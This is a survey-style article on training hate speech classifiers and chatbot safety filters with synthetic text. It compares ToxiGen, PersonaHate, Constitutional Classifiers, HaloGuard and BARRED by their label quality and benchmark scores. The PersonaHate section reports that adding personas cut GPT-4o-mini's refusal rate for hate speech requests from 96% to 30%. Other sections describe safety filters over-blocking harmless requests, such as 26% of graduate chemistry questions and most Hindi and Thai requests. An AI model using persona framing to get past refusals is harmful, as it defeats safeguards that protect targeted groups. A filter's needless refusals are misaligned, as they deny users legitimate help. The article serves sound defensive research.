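Pecher and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to a lack of variety and information in the synthetic texts. They made no special effort to get varied text from the generator, so a better prompt might delay the levelling-off. They also tested sarcasm detection in English, where adding examples of either kind made little difference and training on human data scored up to four points higher. None of their tasks involved harm. If the pattern holds for harm classifiers, a builder with a few dozen real examples can expect the first hundred synthetic ones to help, but shouldn't expect 30,000 synthetic examples to help as much as 30,000 real posts.

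### Open models as generators

In *ToxiLab*, Hui, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked six families of open models for hate speech and for texts targeting public figures. Every model produced valid texts about public figures at least half the time. For hate speech, Mistral and Vicuna succeeded at least 85% of the time, Falcon at most 30%, and Llama 2 and Bloom at most 10%, while Gemma refused. The models were released in 2024 or earlier, so these rates are out of date, but they show how much the choice of generator can matter.

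The researchers also counted duplicates in batches of prompted text. Between 6% and 13% of the hateful texts were duplicates, compared with 1% to 5% of the harmless ones. Harmful sexual texts also repeated more than harmless ones in all five batches. The prompts may explain part of the difference, because they confined harmful texts to one subject but let harmless texts be about almost anything. With one prompt, doubling the number of hateful texts from about 1,450 to 2,900 raised the share of duplicates from 6% to 13%. Exact copies add no new wording, so duplication is one way the benefit of adding synthetic data can level off.

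Hui and colleagues then trained a Mistral model further on real harmful and harmless texts and used it as a generator. To compare generators, they trained a small neural network on each generator's output and tested it on 2,500 texts per category. The ranges below cover different lengths of training.

| Generator | F1, hate | F1, sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, prompting only | 0.608 | 0.534 |
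| GPT-4, prompting only | 0.628 | 0.591 |
| Mistral, trained on the same category | 0.540–0.590 | 0.587–0.755 |
| Mistral, trained on hate, sexual content and violence | 0.586–0.672 | 0.782–0.835 |

For hate speech, training the generator further on hate alone gave worse results than prompting the original model, contrary to the paper's claim that further-trained generators consistently beat prompting. Training on three kinds of harm gave the best results, perhaps because the mixture kept the generator from copying a narrow set of examples.

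These scores can't show whether synthetic text improves a harm classifier, because the comparison doesn't include one trained only on human data. They are also hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which reports F1 scores of just 0.17 to 0.25 for hate in similar experiments.

### Finding the examples worth keeping

A builder can remove exact copies easily, but texts can be redundant without being identical. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, looked for useful texts by recording how a classifier's predictions change as it learns. Training passes over the data several times, and after each pass the classifier gives every text's recorded label a probability. Three numbers summarise the record:

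- Confidence is the average of these probabilities.
- Variability is their standard deviation.
- Correctness is the share of passes on which the classifier chooses the recorded label.

If a classifier gives the label "hateful" probabilities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 for one post over four passes, the confidence is 0.6, the variability about 0.25 and the correctness 50%, so the classifier learned something from this post. A post that gets 0.99 every time is easy and may be redundant. One that stays at 0.1 is either very hard or mislabelled.

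Lago and colleagues applied this to synthetic and human data for four language tasks, none about harm. In one, a classifier sorts film reviews into five levels of sentiment. They trained RoBERTa either on all the texts from a source or on a third of them, with the third chosen in different ways. The table gives the percentage accuracy on Yelp reviews, an out-of-domain test on which guessing would score about 20%.

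| Texts used | Llama 3.1 | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 38.9 | 37.6 | 38.7 | 44.1 | 57.1 |
| Random third | 38.6 | 20.0 | 39.3 | 46.3 | 56.6 |
| Third with highest confidence | 20.0 | 31.6 | 22.1 | 23.0 | 57.3 |
| Third with highest correctness | 41.5 | 38.3 | 31.8 | 47.6 | 58.9 |

The easiest human texts were as useful as the whole human set, but the easiest synthetic texts were often nearly useless. A likely reason is that the easiest synthetic texts repeat the same few obvious phrases, while easy human texts still vary. ChatGPT's edits with the word "filthy", which had the highest learnability scores in the 2023 comparison, may be examples of this repetition in hate speech.

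Selecting by correctness worked better. For three of the four generators, training on the third of the texts selected this way gave better results than training on all of them, probably because this selection drops mislabelled texts without keeping only the most obvious examples. With Qwen3, the selected third did worse than a random third, and the score of 20.0 for Olmo's random third suggests that some training runs failed. The method is therefore promising but not dependable. Like PVI, it can also miss label errors that follow a pattern, such as refusals labelled "hateful".

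Changing the prompt did not remove the need for selection. Lago and colleagues tried four prompts, including one that asked for ambiguous examples, and none consistently changed how easy the texts were to learn. They also had to discard many near-duplicates, and often generated 3 to 25 times as much text as they needed to match the size of the human data.

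## Hate speech generated through personas

*PersonaHate* changes the speaker in each prompt to make generated hate speech more varied. It has language models write as more than 2,000 characters, many of them modelled on people who post hate online. Small classifiers trained on these texts perform nearly as well as much larger models on four benchmarks. But when a classifier already trained on human-written hate speech was also trained on these texts, most of the improvement was on the one benchmark written by language models.

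### Labels taken from the prompt

Earlier model-written collections did not use personas. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them meant to be toxic. They gathered toxic and non-toxic example sentences about each group, some from websites and some from GPT-3's own better answers, and had GPT-3 write more like them. Only about 2% of the statements contain slurs or swear words, so the hate in the collection is mostly subtle. Each group also appears about equally often under both labels, which should keep a classifier from relying on the group's name to predict the label.

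The researchers gave each statement the same label as its prompt. To check the labels, they had annotators judge one statement from each of 125 prompts. The annotators agreed with 95.2% of the "benign" labels but only 67.7% of the "toxic" ones. If those rates hold for the whole collection, nearly one label in five is wrong, and most of the errors are harmless statements about minorities labelled toxic. According to the paper's abstract, annotators considered 94.5% of the toxic examples hate speech, but that figure covers only statements the annotators had already judged toxic, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the labels.

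About 14,000 of the statements came from ALICE, a method for producing texts that fool a classifier. While GPT-3 continues a toxic prompt, ALICE favours words that make an existing classifier more confident that the text is harmless. Annotators found only 40.3% of these statements toxic. ALICE had apparently removed the toxicity from many of them, so they were mislabelled as toxic and the classifier was right to judge them harmless.

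Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, merged ToxiGen with four other collections and called ToxiGen's labels "particularly noisy" because they came from the prompts. They had students relabel about 11,500 of the merged texts. Against the students' labels, classifiers were about 20% more accurate on GPT-3's texts than on human-written ones. Machine-written hate therefore seems easier to classify, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a classifier will work on real posts.

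Training on ToxiGen helped anyway. Hartvigsen and colleagues measured the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random toxic text a higher score than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance). The training raised the AUC of HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive Reddit comments, from 0.60 to 0.71, 0.60 to 0.67 and 0.47 to 0.66 on three human-written collections. A classifier can't raise its AUC just by flagging more posts, so this is better evidence of real learning than the macro-F1 gains from paraphrases.

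### GPT-3 text as a full replacement

Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz (2024), in *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets*, tested whether generated text could replace human posts altogether. For each of six data sets, they trained one copy of GPT-3 Curie on the toxic posts and another on the rest, then generated about 40,000 texts with each. Label filtering kept most of the harmless texts but far fewer of the toxic ones, including only 1,521 of 42,540 for one collection of tweets. The researchers suspect that GPT-3's safeguards prevented it from writing hate speech.

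They compared classifiers trained only on synthetic text with classifiers trained on the original posts, using both the full data and a version with classes of equal size. The classifiers trained on synthetic text were significantly worse in four of the twelve comparisons, spread over three data sets. In the worst case, macro-F1 fell from 92 to 46.

The other eight comparisons don't show that the synthetic text was as good. Each had only five runs and a strict significance threshold, so even a fall from 70 to 51 was not significant. The test posts also seem to have come from the data used to train GPT-3 and the filter, which would favour the synthetic text.

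### Choosing the speakers

PersonaHate builds on the observation that a small share of users write much of the hate speech online. GPT-4o was given long, hostile posts from /pol/, a board known for extremism on the forum 4chan, and described the likely writer of each. One of these personas is a frustrated television viewer who resents male characters deferring to women. Removing near-duplicates left 257,473 personas from 4chan. Another 200,000 general-purpose personas came from a collection called PersonaHub, for a total of about 457,000.

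They needed only a few thousand, and a random sample would contain many similar political commentators. They therefore used farthest point sampling, which looks for personas unlike those already chosen. A language model first turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar descriptions close together. The method starts with a random persona and then repeatedly adds the persona i that has the largest value of

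min over chosen j of (1 − eᵢ · eⱼ)

Here eᵢ and eⱼ are embeddings scaled to length one, and the expression in brackets is the distance between two personas. The minimum is the distance from persona i to the nearest one already chosen.

Suppose there are five personas on a line, and the method starts with commentator B:

| Persona | Position | Distance to nearest chosen, first step | Distance to nearest chosen, second step |
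|---|---|---|---|
| Commentator A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Commentator B | 1 | already chosen | already chosen |
| Commentator C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Football fan | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Retired nurse | 10 | 9 | already chosen |

The first step adds the nurse and the second adds the football fan. A random choice of three would include at least two of the commentators seven times in ten.

The researchers chose 1,285 personas from 4chan and 1,000 from PersonaHub in this way. The average distance between a chosen persona and its nearest chosen neighbour was 0.42, compared with 0.31 under random sampling. The method also favours odd descriptions, since a garbled one is far from everything else. The researchers did not test whether the choice of personas improves the trained classifier.

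### Labels from six judges

The researchers combined each persona with 34 groups, from atheists to undocumented people, and asked for both positive and negative views. They gave the resulting 155,380 prompts to eight models, which produced 791,283 usable texts. Llama 3.1 produced usable text for 99% of the prompts and Claude 3 Haiku for 12%. In a separate test, adding a persona cut GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate from 96% to 30%, while Claude 3 Haiku still refused 88% of the time.

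Six judges then labelled every text: four general language models and two moderation tools, Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's. A text counted as hateful if at least four judges labelled it hateful, and only 13.9% of the texts met this threshold. Labels taken from the prompts would have been much less accurate. Even if every request for positive views had produced a usable text, at least 35% of the texts from requests for negative views were not hateful according to the judges. Judging the text itself also reduces the problem of refusals labelled "hateful", because a judge should label a refusal harmless.

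Kath and colleagues describe a similar vote among three models on media bias. Classifiers trained on the majority labels outperformed the models that voted. Voting cancels errors that models make independently, but not errors they share. The same survey reports that models trained with human feedback to be safe, such as GPT-3.5, tend to flag too much content.

All six of PersonaHate's judges also flagged more posts than human annotators had when the researchers tested them on HateXplain, a collection of labeled posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. The researchers used this test to choose the four-vote rule. The last column of this table is calculated from the other published figures.

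| Rule | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 81.7% | 71.8% | 95.1% | 81.8% | 29% |
| At least 3 of 6 votes | 78.4% | 67.8% | 95.9% | 79.4% | 35% |
| At least 4 of 6 votes | 82.6% | 74.2% | 91.8% | 82.1% | 24% |
| At least 5 of 6 votes | 83.3% | 81.8% | 79.1% | 80.4% | 13% |
| All 6 votes | 67.6% | 85.2% | 30.7% | 45.1% | 4% |

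The four-vote rule barely beat the best single judge on F1, and it flagged about a quarter of the harmless posts. A classifier trained on these labels may learn to flag posts as readily as the rule did. Requiring five votes would have nearly halved the false alarms but missed 21% of the hateful posts instead of 8%. Some apparent false alarms may be errors in HateXplain's labels, since its annotators agreed only moderately.

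The labels did better in a check on 400 of the generated texts. The majority of three human annotators agreed with the judges on 87% of them, and on 98% of the 281 texts where the annotators were unanimous. The sample was chosen to cover every level of agreement among the judges, so it probably contained more doubtful cases than the full corpus.

For the training set, the researchers took up to 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless texts per group. Only atheists and heterosexual people had fewer than 1,000 hateful texts. Half of the final set's 67,452 texts are hateful. This balance should stop a group's name from predicting the label, provided the texts are about the requested group. The judges voted only on whether a text was hateful, so they would not have caught texts about the wrong group, which are common in Casula and Tonelli's generated sets.

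### Results on four benchmarks

Three of the four benchmarks consist of human-written posts: HateXplain, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and the Davidson tweet collection. The fourth, HateBenchSet, contains 7,838 machine-written texts about the same 34 groups as PersonaHate. The next table gives F1 for hate, with a separate average for the three human-written benchmarks.

| Classifier | Human-written, average | Machine-written | All four, average |
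|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on PersonaHate | 70.4 | 87.1 | 74.6 |
| DeBERTa-v3, trained on PersonaHate | 73.7 | 88.9 | 77.5 |
| *Learning from the Worst* classifier | 73.8 | 79.4 | 75.2 |
| The same, further trained on PersonaHate | 73.8 | 87.8 | 77.3 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 77.1 | 82.7 | 78.5 |
| The same, further trained on PersonaHate | 76.3 | 87.1 | 79.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompting only | 68.2 | 78.3 | 70.7 |
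| The same, further trained on PersonaHate | 75.9 | 85.8 | 78.4 |

DeBERTa-v3 has only 184 million parameters, yet it scored within about a point of Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 78.6 when prompted to classify the same texts. DeBERTa-v3 was also 96 times as fast. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had the highest average in the comparison, 81.1.

The third and fourth rows are for the RoBERTa classifier that Vidgen and colleagues trained on texts people had written to fool it. Further training on PersonaHate raised its average from 75.2 to 77.3. The paper's introduction gives 78.1, but its results section gives 77.3 in both the table and the text. The entire gain came from the machine-written benchmark. The classifier's average on the human-written benchmarks stayed at 73.8, because it improved on Measuring Hate Speech but got worse on the other two. Cardiff-RoBERTa, which had already been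 trained on 13 English hate speech data sets, lost almost a point on the human-written benchmarks.

The Llama-3.1-8B results are stronger evidence for PersonaHate, because the model gained 7.7 points on the human-written benchmarks and improved on all three. But it had no earlier training specific to this task, so another labelled hate speech dataset might have helped it as much.

The paper reports no false positive rates, but its accuracy figures suggest that DeBERTa-v3 raises more false alarms than Claude Opus 4.6. DeBERTa-v3 misclassified 20.6% of texts and Claude Opus 4.6 misclassified 17.2%, though their F1 scores for hate were nearly the same. On a single test set, this could happen only if DeBERTa-v3 caught more of the hateful texts and flagged more of the harmless ones. These figures are averages over four sets, so the inference is approximate. The researchers also removed posts labelled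 "offensive" but not hateful from the tests. A hate speech classifier would be likely to raise false alarms on such posts, which include a lot of ordinary swearing.

### What personas, generators and groups contribute

The researchers tested the effect of personas on the variety of the texts, but not on the classifiers. With GPT-4o-mini, the average distance between the embeddings of two texts was 0.42 without personas and 0.58 with them. However, GPT-4o-mini refuses nearly all direct requests, so the texts it wrote without personas may be an unusual sample. Personas that differed more also tended to produce texts that differed more, with a correlation of 0.61. Variety in wording increased less. In samples of equal size, 34.5% of PersonaHate's word pairs were distinct, compared with 32.5% for HateBenchSet, whose prompts had no personas, so it is unclear how much personas reduce the repetitive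 insults found in other generated collections.

For generators and groups, the researchers trained DeBERTa-v3 on smaller selections of the data:

| Training texts | Generators | Groups | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 64.5 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 1 | 70.8 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 34 | 72.6 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5 | 72.4 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 34 | 74.7 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 5 | 76.4 |
| 20,000 | 8 | 10 | 74.3 |
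| 34,000 | 8 | 17 | 75.6 |
| 67,000 | 8 | 34 | 77.6 |

The paper's text gives different values for several of these rows, but the values here match its significance tests. Based on these values, using several generators seems to matter more than covering many groups. With the number of texts held constant, going from one generator to eight added 6.3 points at the smaller size and 4.0 at the larger, while adding groups contributed about two points at each size. The paper reports a gain of 10.2 points from wider group coverage, but it compares 2,000 texts about one group with 10,000 texts about 34, so much of the gain may come from the extra data.

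The larger selections give further reason to doubt that adding groups helps. Ten thousand texts about five groups gave a better classifier than 20,000 about ten or 34,000 about 17. Training on the full set, nearly seven times as large as the 10,000-text selection, raised the score by only 1.2 points over that selection. This resembles the levelling-off that Pecher and colleagues saw with synthetic text for other tasks.

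The same problem affects a test on 12 groups that a small Qwen model had handled badly. Training on roughly 2,000 texts about the group being tested raised average F1 from 28 to 56, and training on the full set raised it to 80. The researchers credit the wider coverage, but the full set was also more than thirty times as large.

### Human posts against synthetic ones

None of these experiments compares PersonaHate with the same number of human-written posts. The nearest comparison is between the two RoBERTa classifiers in the results table. The one trained on people's adversarial texts scored higher on human-written posts (73.8 to 70.4), while the one trained on PersonaHate scored higher on machine-written text (87.1 to 79.4). This suggests that classifiers do best on the kind of text they were trained on. However, the training sets differed in size, and the older public data used to train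 the first classifier may overlap with the benchmarks.

PersonaHate also depends on human data, although its training texts are synthetic. More than half of the chosen personas come from real hateful posts, and the researchers used HateXplain, which is also one of the benchmarks, to set the voting rule. A builder without access to such data couldn't reproduce the whole method.

The method's greatest practical advantage may be speed. For a benchmark of newer topics, such as hostility over vaccines and masks, the researchers generated 540 texts using 200 personas. Training on these raised F1 from 61.0 to 76.7 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2 to 69.9 for Vidgen and colleagues' classifier. GPT-4o-mini scored 69.8 without training. When a new kind of hate appears, a developer could generate 540 texts long before annotators could find and label that many real posts. Here too, the study did not test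 training on 540 real posts for comparison.

*ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) compared synthetic text with real posts. Its method avoids asking a language model for hate speech. Llama 3.2 writes only neutral texts, while small networks, one for each type of toxicity, learn to write toxic texts from real examples. Training alternates between moving the toxic texts away from the neutral ones in meaning and making them hard for another network to distinguish from real posts.

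Li and colleagues trained classifiers on half of the real training data from each of four hate speech collections, then filled the other half in different ways. These are the average macro-F1 scores:

| Added data | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| Real posts | 54.8 | 57.6 |
| ToxiGAN | 55.2 | 57.3 |
| Mistral, prompted with five real examples | 54.8 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompting | 53.2 | 55.6 |
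| Random word changes (EDA) | 54.4 | 56.4 |

ToxiGAN's texts were about as useful as real posts, and GPT-4o's added little or nothing. But even the real posts raised the scores by only 1.6 to 2.4 points, and random word changes produced at least half of that gain. All the tests were in-domain, so they don't show whether ToxiGAN's texts would be as useful as real posts on data from another platform.

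## Safety filters trained on text generated from a written policy

A company that wants to filter requests to a chatbot can start from a written policy instead of a collection of posts. A language model reads each rule, then writes requests that break it and requests that don't. Filters trained on this text do well on public benchmarks, but they can still flag a quarter of expert chemistry questions or two thirds of harmless requests in some languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic so that the filter doesn't learn to label requests by words like "malware". It doesn't test the effect of the pairs in isolation, and no study in this section compares its synthetic training data with human-written data.

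### From rules to training examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained filters to block requests for help with chemical weapons. The harmful part of the written policy, which the paper calls a constitution, covers acquiring, producing and using restricted chemicals. The harmless part lists ordinary chemistry, such as that of baking, and everyday topics, such as gardening. It also lists harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because the filters were meant to ignore them.

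A language model without the usual safety training wrote requests for every category, then wrote harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model removed any refusals. The researchers then created variants by translating and paraphrasing the texts and disguising some of the requests. They also added harmless texts from outside contractors.

Using a model without safety training avoids most of the refusals that appeared in ChatGPT's hate speech edits. Sharma and colleagues warn that even such a model sometimes refuses or writes off-topic text, and that leaving those outputs in the training data can make the classifier worse.

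The harmless rules also helped the filter catch harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues trained one version without the text generated from those rules, keeping only the fixed pool of other harmless texts. Including the generated text improved detection by over 40%, because the researchers set the threshold to keep false alarms below fixed limits. A classifier that gives harmless requests high scores needs a higher threshold, which lets more harmful requests through. Leaving out any one of the three kinds of harmless topic also made the classifiers worse.

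However, harmless examples can be too close to the harmful ones. The researchers had a model generate more requests but left them out of the chemistry filter's training data, because the supposedly harmless ones overlapped with the forbidden categories and added label noise.

### Why expert chemistry questions set off the filter

Sharma and colleagues measured false alarms on several kinds of text, including MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

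| Test | Blocked by the filters |
|---|---|
| 5,000 conversations with Claude on any subject | 0.38% |
| 1,000 chemistry questions from chatbot users | 3.4% |
| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.5% |
| GPQA chemistry questions | 26% |

The first two figures count only the refusals that the filters added to the chatbot's own. The 0.38% amounts to about 19 conversations, and most users would never notice it. A chemist asking graduate-level questions would trigger the filter about one time in four.

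The researchers attribute the 26% to the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry. Among classifiers that caught the same share of harmful requests, the larger ones generally flagged fewer of the exam questions.

The policy may be another cause. Most of its harmless chemistry topics are everyday or school subjects, such as cosmetics, cleaning products and high-school lab work. A graduate-level question about a synthesis may have resembled the harmful training texts more than the harmless ones. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false alarms by adding harmless categories for topics that an earlier version had wrongly blocked.

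Anthropic took a similar approach in August 2026, when it rewrote the policy behind Fable 5's biology filter. It described harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and checked that the retrained filter still caught harmful and dual-use research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that virology and toxicology work remains blocked. The 85% drop in diversions is hard to interpret as a drop in errors, because some of it may come from a more permissive policy and some of the remaining blocks are deliberate even when the person asking means no harm.

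### What the second generation changed

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, kept the synthetic training data but changed how the filter works. The 2025 system used one classifier for requests and another that classified replies without the requests. The new system classifies each reply together with its request, because a reply that seems harmless by itself may be harmful as an answer to a particular question.

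It also works in two stages. The first is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the chatbot's internal activations and takes almost no extra computation. Exchanges that the probe flags go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. A false alarm in the first stage only adds some computation, so the first probe can have a low threshold for flagging. In an earlier two-stage version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

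On real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system. The two systems followed different policies and the researchers measured them on different traffic, so the improvement may not be exactly sevenfold. The method of generating training data changed little, so most of the improvement probably came from the new design and newer underlying models.

### Requests that differ only in intent

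*HaloGuard 1.0* applies Anthropic's method to an open filter that covers many more kinds of harm. Astroware AI built it from Qwen3.5 language models in two sizes, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. The filter checks requests to a chatbot but not the chatbot's replies. It counts a plain insult as safe because the insult contains no request, so it isn't a hate speech classifier.

The policy covers 29 harmful areas and 17 everyday ones, divided into 2,940 narrow topics. Each harmful topic has a list of words that appear in both harmful and harmless requests, and a list of the harmless uses that a filter is most likely to confuse with it. For the use of accelerants in arson, the shared words include "accelerant" and "ignition point", and the harmless uses include fire investigation and fire science teaching.

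The developers then wrote a harmless partner for every harmful topic. The partner keeps the topic and, where possible, the vocabulary, but replaces the harmful purpose with one of nine legitimate ones, including law, history, journalism, clinical work and crime detection. The partner of a request for malware that steals passwords might be a question about how investigators traced such malware to its makers. Each partner's description names four to six real laws, court cases, agencies, datasets or incidents, called anchors. It also forbids practical detail, so that the partner doesn't become a harmful request. A check using web searches found and corrected errors in about 3% of the anchors.

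Harmless texts that closely resemble harmful ones are called hard negatives. People who edited sexist texts often removed the gender word, which strengthened the link between the word and the label. HaloGuard's pairs are meant to weaken this link by keeping the sensitive word. This table shows how much of each kind of text the data contain.

| Kind of request | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35% |
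| Harmless, close to a harmful topic | 602,769 | 48% |
| Harmless, everyday | 216,137 | 17% |

If "malware" is equally common in the first two kinds and absent from the third, a request containing it is harmful 42% of the time, compared with 35% for all requests. The word still carries a little information, but far too little to decide the label.

A filter may also flag requests unrelated to any harmful topic, perhaps because of an aggressive tone or unusual formatting. Training on everyday requests, such as those for recipes or programming help, might correct this error, which hard negatives about malware and arson won't fix.

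The anchors could also create a new shortcut. If the names of laws and agencies appear mainly in harmless requests, the filter may learn to treat requests that cite a law as safe, and still flag a plain question such as "How does malware spread?" The developers reduce this risk by adding the same framings, such as a claim that the request is for research, to both sides of a pair. They do not test whether the filter relies on the anchors.

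### Style and prompts taken from earlier datasets

Generated requests tend to be tidy and explicit, unlike what people type into a chatbot. HaloGuard's generator therefore retrieves a real or benchmark prompt on a related topic and copies its length, tone and vocabulary. It writes the harmful request and its harmless partner together in the same style, so that a classifier can't use style to predict the label. Language models tend to write longer texts than requested, so the developers ask for shorter texts than they want. A final step rewrites some of the texts to sound more like human writing.

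HaloGuard's data is less purely synthetic than its description suggests, because many of these prompts come from earlier collections, including WildGuard (49,550 records), Aegis (32,582), XSTest (20,963), WildChat (5,603) and ToxicChat (5,082). These five supplied about 113,800 records. If each record entered the final data once, they would make up 9% of it, and about 24% of the English data, because most of the other records are translations. The developers may have repeated some of them, which would raise both shares.

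Explicit pairs are also a minority of the data. The developers drew the final set from a pool in which 231,231 records belong to a pair. Judging from the other published counts, these records make up between a quarter and a third of the pool.

### Refusals and other accidental shortcuts

An early version of HaloGuard learned to treat non-Latin scripts as a sign of harm because its developers had translated only the harmful requests into other languages. The filter classified the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty. The developers responded by translating both the harmful and harmless sides of each pair into 46 other languages.

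Translation also reintroduced refusals that were harder to spot. When one model refused in Swahili, a search for English refusal phrases missed the refusal, and it entered the data labeled "harmless". The developers now score how similar each translation is in meaning to 16 standard refusals, where 1 means identical. Refusals score 0.85 to 0.95 and real requests score 0.40 to 0.61, so the developers discard anything above 0.72. This works much better than searching for "As a language model", the phrase that Sen and colleagues used.

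A model used for checking can also be wrong. When a harmful request is translated, a second model checks that the translation keeps its intent. In a trial with Amharic, this model rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks showed to be accurate. The developers switched off this check for several African languages because it would have discarded nearly all the harmful examples.

Pairs also create a problem when a builder splits the data into training and test sets. If a harmful request is in the training set and its partner is in the test set, the filter may recognise the topic, which can distort its score in either direction. HaloGuard's developers therefore keep each request, its partner, and all their variants and translations in the same set.

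### HaloGuard's benchmark scores

The developers compared HaloGuard with other open filters on seven public benchmarks. Four come from the Aegis, ToxicChat and WildGuard collections, whose training portions also supplied prompts for HaloGuard. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests contain only harmful requests, so a filter that flags everything would get a perfect score on them. Only OpenAI's moderation set both contains harmless texts and is absent from HaloGuard's listed prompt sources. The table gives F1 for harmful requests, averaged within each group.

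| Filter | Four related benchmarks | OpenAI moderation set | Two all-harmful benchmarks | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | 82.5 | 72.1 | 99.2 | 85.8 |
| NemoGuard, 8B | 81.4 | 81.0 | 86.9 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 83.8 | 68.8 | 99.8 | 86.2 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen, 7B | 84.1 | 74.1 | 99.4 | 87.0 |
| HaloGuard, 0.8B | 88.5 | 83.7 | 99.4 | 90.9 |
| HaloGuard, 4B | 89.5 | 87.4 | 99.6 | 92.1 |

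HaloGuard has the highest average, although its smaller version is about a tenth the size of the other models in the table. It also has the highest score on the OpenAI set, so the borrowed prompts can't fully explain its lead.

The smaller HaloGuard flagged 4.3% of harmless requests and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. For the larger version, different parts of the document give false positive rates of 2.4%, 3.5% and 4.7%, so it is unclear whether the extra size reduced false positives. The document gives no false positive rates for the other filters, so its claim of a better balance between false positives and misses is supported only by F1 scores.

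The developers also argue that many of the errors come from wrong benchmark labels. They reviewed 1,420 errors against HaloGuard's own policy and concluded that the benchmark label was wrong in 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the false alarms. One example is "Tell me a joke about men", which a benchmark labels harmful. After correcting these labels, they put the smaller version's miss rate at 3.1% instead of 9.5%.

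Some of the corrections are surely right, but the method favours HaloGuard. The developers checked only the cases where the filter disagreed with the benchmark. The filter may have agreed with some wrong labels, and correcting those labels would have lowered its score. Other filters' scores would probably also rise if their developers reviewed the filters' errors against their own policies.

No experiment tests HaloGuard trained without the pairs. The filter also differs from its rivals in its base model, the amount of training data, the detail of its policy and its use of real prompts, and any of these could explain its lead. The nearest evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, whose classifiers got worse when trained without harmless text generated from the policy. But those harmless texts were not paired with particular harmful ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether pairing helps.

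An experiment could isolate the effect of the pairing by replacing the harmless partners with the same number of other harmless requests about the same topics. It would also need to check whether the filter misses more harmful requests, since training on the pairs may lead it to discount real evidence of bad intent.

### False alarms in other languages

The developers also tested HaloGuard on PolyGuardPrompts, a set of requests in 17 languages. These are the results for the smaller version, with the share of harmful requests in the training data for each group of languages.

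| Language group | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed | Harmful share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 45.4% |
| European and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% | 26.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 25.4% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 27.7% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 28.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 30.1% |

This table almost certainly reports results on PolyGuardPrompts, although the document presents it as a separate internal test. The average F1 is the same, 86.1, and the group results produce the published averages when weighted by the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts. If the tests are the same, "Indic" means only Hindi and "Southeast Asian" means only Thai.

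On this multilingual test, HaloGuard wrongly flagged 22% of harmless English requests, a higher rate than for other European languages. The developers describe the false alarms as a problem with languages other than English because the rate in every language group is well above the 4.3% that HaloGuard achieved on the English benchmarks. But HaloGuard missed very few harmful requests on this test, which suggests a lower threshold than in the benchmark comparison. For most languages, the high rate may therefore have more to do with the threshold or the test than with translation.

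Hindi and Thai are exceptions, and the larger HaloGuard reduced their rates only to 60.7% and 52.6%. Poor translations or base models that are less capable in these languages seem more likely causes than the developers' explanation, a shortage of harmful training examples in those groups. The table shows a larger share of harmful examples in both groups than in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and a shortage would normally make a filter flag less.

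### Checking labels by debate

A model that writes requests close to the boundary of a policy will often mislabel some of them. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, have models debate each label before accepting it. They tested the method on four company rules rather than on hate speech or dangerous requests. One rule forbids a customer service agent from revealing employees' GPS locations, and another task is to decide whether a text contains health advice.

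The method needs a description of the rule and a few unlabelled examples. GPT-5-mini first lists ways cases can vary, then writes a borderline case for a randomly chosen label and gives a reason for that label. Three copies of the model then debate the label. One, the advocate, always defends it, while the other two act as judges and may change their verdicts over two rounds. If both judges accept the label, the case enters the training data. If not, the generator rewrites the case using their objections and resubmits it, up to a fixed limit.

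Mazza and Levi compared this with two alternatives. One used the generated cases without any checks, and the other had a single model criticise and revise its own work. These are the accuracies of the trained classifiers:

| Checking method | Human test set | Synthetic test set |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 85% | 99% |
| None | 58% | 65% |
| One model revises its own work | 53% | 65% |

Trained on unchecked examples, the classifier did little better than guessing on the human test set. Wrong labels are a likely reason, since a generator most easily mislabels borderline cases. Self-revision didn't help, and Mazza and Levi suggest that a model without an opponent reinforces its first judgment.

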